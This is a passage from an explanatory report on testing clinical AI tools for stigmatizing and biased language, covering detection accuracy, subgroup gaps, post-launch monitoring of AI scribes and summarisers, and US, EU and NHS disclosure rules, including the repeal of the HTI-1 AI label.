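| *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* | Intensive care notes, addiction terms only | Llama 3 trained on about 54,000 notes | 97.2% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the tasks differ in difficulty. The 5,043 sentences all contained a suspicious word such as "noncompliant", and the software had to decide whether it was stigmatizing in context. In the addiction study, most of the stigmatizing notes contained a listed term such as "alcohol abuse", and most of the neutral ones contained none. When every note contained a listed term and the model had to judge from context, its F1 score fell from 0.970 to 0.896. A simple keyword search, which would flag a patient with a "junky" cough,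 scored 0.340. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of stigmatizing notes that the software catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The addiction study averaged this score with the equivalent one for neutral notes.

A tool's accuracy also depends on its settings. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, accuracy ranged from 51.9% to 70.2% across 12 combinations of model size, randomness and examples. Even the most accurate combination flagged more than half of the neutral notes. Many false alarms came from long notes that described serious illness in neutral terms. Accuracy on discharge summaries averaged 69.0% across all combinations, but software that never flagged anything would have scored 64%, because 64% of the summaries were neutral.

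### Why accuracy falls in daily use

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the notes are stigmatizing. In a hospital the share may be far lower, and false alarms then outnumber correct ones even if the software is good. The addiction study showed this with notes from Wisconsin. On a balanced sample, its trained model had an F1 score of 0.978. On all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were labelled stigmatizing, the score fell to 0.759. If the model still caught about 98% of the stigmatizing notes, that score means only a little over a third of its alerts were correct.

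Missed cases can be just as misleading. Apakama and colleagues report that GPT-4 caught 95% of biased notes. They had two emergency clinicians check 200 Mount Sinai notes, half of which GPT-4 had flagged. The published rates correspond to 84 correct alerts among the 100 flagged notes and 4 missed cases among the 100 unflagged ones, so GPT-4 caught 84 of the 88 biased notes in the sample, or 95%.

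GPT-4 flagged only 3,229 of the 50,000 notes in the full study. If 84% of those flags were correct, it found about 2,700 biased notes. If 4% of the other 46,771 notes were also biased, it missed about 1,900 and caught only about 59% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on four missed notes. A hospital that wants a better one should have people read several hundred notes that the software did not flag.

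GPT-4 was least reliable when it flagged stereotyping. Only 42.9% of those alerts were correct, compared with 82.4% of its alerts for judgmental language.

Some "false alarms" are also disagreements about whether the original label was correct. In the addiction study, a specialist reviewed 93 notes that the trained model had flagged contrary to their original labels, and judged ten of the flags correct. When the researchers prompted the model to explain the 93 flags, its output reversed 45 of them. Other cases depend on knowledge that is not in the note. Haldar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who warns a patient about the dangers of tobacco after she mentions using it in cultural ceremonies. No single word is offensive, but a reader could take the sentence to mean that her culture is a health risk.

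### Unequal detection and resistance from clinicians

Software that detects stigmatizing language can create or hide a difference between patient groups if it works better on one group's notes than on another's. Suppose that 10% of a documentation tool's summaries contain stigmatizing language for both younger and older patients, but the software catches 95% of cases for the younger group and 84% for the older. The hospital would measure rates of 9.5% and 8.4% and wrongly conclude that the tool used stigmatizing language less often for older patients.

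*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found that the detection rates of models trained on thousands of sentences differed by up to 10.8 percentage points between age groups and 6.4 between racial groups. For models given only instructions and a few examples, no gap exceeded 1.5 points. This favours the simpler method, although the evidence is thin for some groups. The dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so one missed sentence changes that group's rate by 1.4 points. It is safest to have people check a sample of notes from each group.

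The same paper warns that clinicians may resist software that seems to monitor their language, or leave out relevant details to avoid an alert. A doctor who deletes "refused insulin" to silence a warning may endanger the patient more than the phrase did. Suggesting a neutral alternative, such as "declined insulin because of the cost", would help if the doctor knows the reason. Clinicians rated GPT-4's suggested rewordings above 9 out of 10 on average in a study by Apakama and colleagues, who nevertheless advise against changing notes automatically. Huang and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the note before making a decision did little to correct its advice.

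Reporting results by ward or shift, rather than by named doctor, would also help. Apakama and colleagues found flagged language in 9.6% of notes from night shifts and 5.3% of notes from day shifts. The patients who arrive at night may differ, but fatigue and staffing could also contribute, and disciplining individual doctors would not fix those problems.

### After launch

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends testing again after any change to the model, its instructions, its randomness settings or the system that retrieves records for it. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce such changes. The paper also advises keeping the original outputs and a record of every version. The hospital should keep the records it uses for testing private, so that the vendor can't adjust the tool to pass. It should also test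 the complete product, especially if several copies of a model discuss each case, because their discussion can preserve a bias.

Repeating the full test every month may be impractical. For a minor update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred records and compare the summaries for length, missing facts and wording. This sample is too small to rule out a modest bias, but it can show that the summaries have changed enough to justify the full test.

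Live monitoring cannot isolate the effect of a demographic label, because real patients differ in other ways too. The hospital should save each draft before a doctor edits it, then measure how often the tool copies a stigmatizing phrase from the record and how often it adds one. It can compare both rates between groups. If stigmatizing language appears in 8% of one group's summaries and 10% of another's, the hospital needs about 3,200 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many takes 16 months for a group with 200 discharges a month.

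Patients may notice a problem sooner. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large survey in which 10% of patients felt judged or offended by something in their records. Complaints can reveal a phrase that nobody had thought to put on the list, but they can't show how common a fault is, because many patients never read their notes.

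## Disclosure rules and surveys of hospital practice

A vendor could run such a test once and give the results to every hospital that buys the tool. Whether it must do so depends on the country, who sold the tool and what the tool does. In the United States, the main federal requirement to describe AI in certified health record software ends on 28 December 2026.

### The American label for decision support

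The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the standards for certified EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports the department's estimate that certified software supports the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians.

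ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and funded the tool, whom it is meant for, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses and whether the tool relies on patients' demographic data or social circumstances. Many people call this set of disclosures a model card or compare it to a nutrition label.

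Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains that the rule requires developers to disclose whether their systems have had external testing. The rule does not require any particular kind of test, so a developer that had arranged no external testing could comply by disclosing that.

HTI-1 also misses much of the market. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) notes that the developer of a certified record system has no duty to describe a tool that the hospital built itself or bought from another company, even if the tool's output appears inside the certified software. A scribe from a separate company therefore needs no label, although its drafts go straight into the record. A summariser supplied by the EHR vendor is more likely to be covered, because HIMSS includes language models among the technologies that can count as predictive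 decision support. But the tool must still support a decision, and software that only drafts a note is hard to fit into that category.

### The repeal

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (now ONC) proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage their tools' risks. The proposal would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule, released in October 2026, cut 14 criteria and revised seven. ONC did remove the AI label, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

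ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets its main effective date at 60 days after publication. Nonalgorithmic gives that date as 28 December. The HTI-1 duties apply until then, so hospitals have a few weeks left to save copies of the labels for tools they already use.

The proposal would also delete the requirement that certified software be able to record a patient's gender identity, pronouns and the name they use. ONC had already stopped enforcing this requirement before ASTP/ONC proposed deleting it. If a record has no field for pronouns, a scribe is less likely to get them right, and it is harder for a hospital to compare transgender patients' notes with other patients' notes.

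### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued under it (Federal Register, 2024) includes 45 CFR 92.210, which covers "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the compliance date.

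The rule covers even a paper triage flowchart if it supports clinical decisions that affect care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A model that recommends an urgency level is clearly covered, and a summary that a doctor uses to choose treatment probably is too. An AI scribe is a doubtful case because its vendor may call it an administrative tool, but the next clinician makes decisions from the note.

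The duty to identify risky tools suits older software better than language models. A kidney equation that adjusts for race has an explicit variable for it. A language model has no such variable, but the record it processes may state the patient's race in the first line, so a careful hospital would identify the model as one of these tools. Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing phrases could change a model's advice, but a word like "noncompliant" does not measure any of the listed characteristics. A hospital could therefore review every tool that uses race or sex and still miss this source of unequal care.

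Section 92.210 does not require anyone to publish results or give them to patients. Hospitals also need information from vendors to comply with it. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* reports that organisations told the department how hard it was to find out whether a tool had discriminatory features. Yet ONC cited this rule as a reason for ending the label. After 28 December, hospitals will still have to look for bias, but certified vendors will no longer have to supply some of the evidence.

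The rule's force in practice is uncertain. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) shows that the regulations were still in the federal code in July 2026. But the American College of Radiology reported that the government had taken several compliance resources offline before the 2025 deadline, amid changing priorities and a large reorganisation of the department.

### Why most documentation tools avoid FDA review

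ONC's other reason for ending the label was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and the agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

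- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the full wording.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition in full.

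The last condition relies on clinicians reviewing one recommendation at a time, which rarely exposes a difference between patient groups.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the new version lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment. It also notes that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

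American companies generally sell AI scribes without FDA review, because drafting a note is different from recommending care. That distinction is weaker when a draft contains a diagnosis or plan that the doctor never said aloud.

### State laws on telling patients

Some states require clinicians to tell patients about their use of AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a health facility or doctor's office produces with generative AI. Each message must carry a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed clinician reads and reviews first, so it does not cover the usual arrangement in which a model drafts a reply and a doctor sends it. However, Biro and colleagues found that physicians often miss errors in such drafts.

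Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. It doesn't require vendors to compare the AI's outputs across patient groups. A patient who learns that AI drafted a message still doesn't know whether another patient with the same question would have received a more useful answer.

### Europe's timetable and NHS England's guidance

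The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which explicitly include emergency triage systems. Other medical software qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. A scribe that only transcribes speech would probably not qualify, but one that interprets a consultation might.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and try to prevent them. Their instructions must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. These requirements are closer to what a hospital needs than anything in American federal law, although the Act does not require paired tests.

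The original timetable applied these duties to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for triage systems and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices.

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI scribes. The agency considers a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations likely to be a medical device, and expects it to have at least Class I status with the British medicines regulator. Suppliers and the organisations that use a scribe must also assess its clinical safety, and those organisations must assess its effect on data protection. Manufacturers generally declare their own compliance for Class I, the lowest risk class, so registration does not show that anyone has compared the notes a scribe produces for different patient groups.

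Most of these rules define a tool by its purpose, so several entries in the table are interpretations.

| Rule | Tool that drafts visit notes | Tool that summarises records | Tool that recommends urgency or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Unlikely to be covered | Possibly, if the EHR vendor supplies it | Yes, if the EHR vendor supplies it |
| Section 1557 | Unclear | Probably, if clinicians use it to decide on care | Yes |
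| FDA device review | Generally not | Generally not | Only if it fails one of the four conditions |
| EU high-risk duties | Only as a device that needs outside assessment | Only as a device that needs outside assessment | Yes for emergency triage; otherwise as for other devices |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Yes | Only as part of a scribe | Not its subject |

### What a useful disclosure would contain

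Voluntary standards fill some of these gaps. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, offers a model card with spaces for a tool's intended use, known risks and biases, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety. In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance advises hospitals to set up oversight of AI, assess tools for risk and bias, keep monitoring them and report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation.

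In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues published the TRIPOD-LLM guideline, a checklist of 19 main items for researchers reporting studies that use language models in healthcare. It covers details that others need to judge or repeat a study, such as the model version and the prompts. A hospital could ask a vendor whether the studies it cites meet the guideline, but even a well-reported study of an earlier model may not show how the current product performs.

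A "fairness" field on a form is also of little use if the vendor fills it with a slogan. The table shows how a vendor might describe an imaginary tool that drafts discharge summaries. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Item | An entry that helps nobody | An entry a hospital could use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Helps clinicians save time" | Drafts discharge summaries in English for adult medical wards; a doctor must edit them; not for triage or billing |
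| Groups tested | "Tested on a diverse population" | Black and White versions of 2,100 real hospital stays; no test yet for patients who need an interpreter |
| Results by group | "No significant bias found" | An essential fact was missing only from the Black version in 90 pairs, and only from the White version in 78 |
| Model version | "Uses the latest AI" | The name and date of the language model, and the version of the instructions used in the test |
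| Update policy | "Continuously improving" | Thirty days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or settings, with new test results |
| Known failures | "AI can make mistakes" | Sometimes leaves out why a patient stopped a medicine; copies "noncompliant" from old notes |

A hospital can calculate the net difference from the two counts in the third row. The difference is 12 in 2,100 pairs, or about 0.6 per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.8. A hospital that had set its limit at two per 100 could accept that result.

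The entry on intended use matters because some doctors use these tools for other purposes, as Derksen and colleagues found in Britain. A test of how a tool words its notes does not show whether those doctors can rely on its advice.

A hospital can demand all of this in its purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 federal attributes into the agreement and requiring the vendor to supply them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less power over a vendor and may not employ anyone who can judge the vendor's answers.

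### What hospitals check

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from their EHR developer. Among the hospitals using models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had done so for bias.

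Hospitals were least likely to check their models if they did not belong to a larger health system, had thin operating margins or did not build models of their own. These hospitals depend most on what the vendor tells them. Most hospitals that used models got them from their EHR developer, and the federal label would soon cover this kind of tool.

Later figures are higher. An ONC analysis of the 2024 survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Practice may well have improved, but part of the increase in bias evaluation from 44% to 74% may reflect differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations.

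Both surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts, and it is hard to judge the quality of a check from a "yes". A hospital could answer "yes" after comparing thousands of paired records or after a single meeting at which a vendor showed a slide. The questions also covered only predictive models, such as a score for sepsis risk, and not how an AI scribe describes different patients.

California's attorney general began asking hospitals about racial bias in their software in August 2022. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports that many hospitals had little insight into how their tools worked and relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced bias. The department gives no percentages, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

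### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

ASTP/ONC argued that hardly anyone used the labels. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that a label had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm. When ONC introduced the requirement, it had estimated that choosing better sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no evidence of such benefits.

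The office published this argument less than a year after the first labels appeared. Hospitals would have had little time to change what they bought, and researchers even less time to publish a study of the effect. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt the $3 billion estimate, but it doesn't show that the labels failed.

ONC's argument is stronger for clinicians at the bedside, since a doctor with 20 patients to see is unlikely to read 31 facts about an algorithm. But according to Nonalgorithmic, most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some pointed out that its main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. These staff need to read it once before the purchase and again after an update.

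Limited evidence suggests that these readers want the information. The California Department of Justice cites a survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but all of them belonged to the Coalition for Health AI, whose members are likely to hold that view. The coalition also introduced its own model cards at 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand because no law required those organisations to take part. However, their participation doesn't show that the cards improved anyone's decisions.

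Cost is another argument for lighter rules. The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but Pennic reports this as the total for the whole rule, which removes or revises 21 criteria, and not for the AI labels alone. Removing the labels also passes some work to hospitals. If 500 hospitals each spent 100 hours of clinicians' time preparing a test of the same product, they would spend 50,000 hours on a task that the vendor could have done once. Even if the vendor did it, each hospital would need a smaller test on its own records, because notes differ from place to place.

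Vendors also worry about trade secrets. A detailed account of training data could help a competitor, and some California hospitals said that important information about their tools was withheld as proprietary. But the Bipartisan Policy Center notes that HTI-1 let developers choose how to describe their tools without handing the models to an outside body. Results by patient group reveal even less about how a product works. They would mainly show a competitor how well it performs, which customers need to know.

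The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. Makers of certified record systems objected that they had to label their tools while other technology companies selling similar ones did not. ONC agreed that it lacked the legal power to treat them alike. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the record vendors, welcomed much of the final rule but did not mention the labels in its statement. A rule that covers a record company's summariser but not a rival's scribe is unfair to the record company and leaves patients unevenly protected. Congress could fix this by extending the labelling duty to every vendor, but ONC could do so only by removing the duty from the vendors it regulates.

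Mandatory labels would also need someone to check them. The California Department of Justice mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims about its products. The developer, Pieces Technologies, sold software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. It had advertised a very low rate of invented content, which a hospital with no way to test it would have had to take on trust.

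Checks on an AI tool after launch can reveal information that no label would. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The public learned this because officials had kept records of the reviews and a campaign group sued to obtain them. Hospitals could use saved drafts from AI scribes for similar checks.
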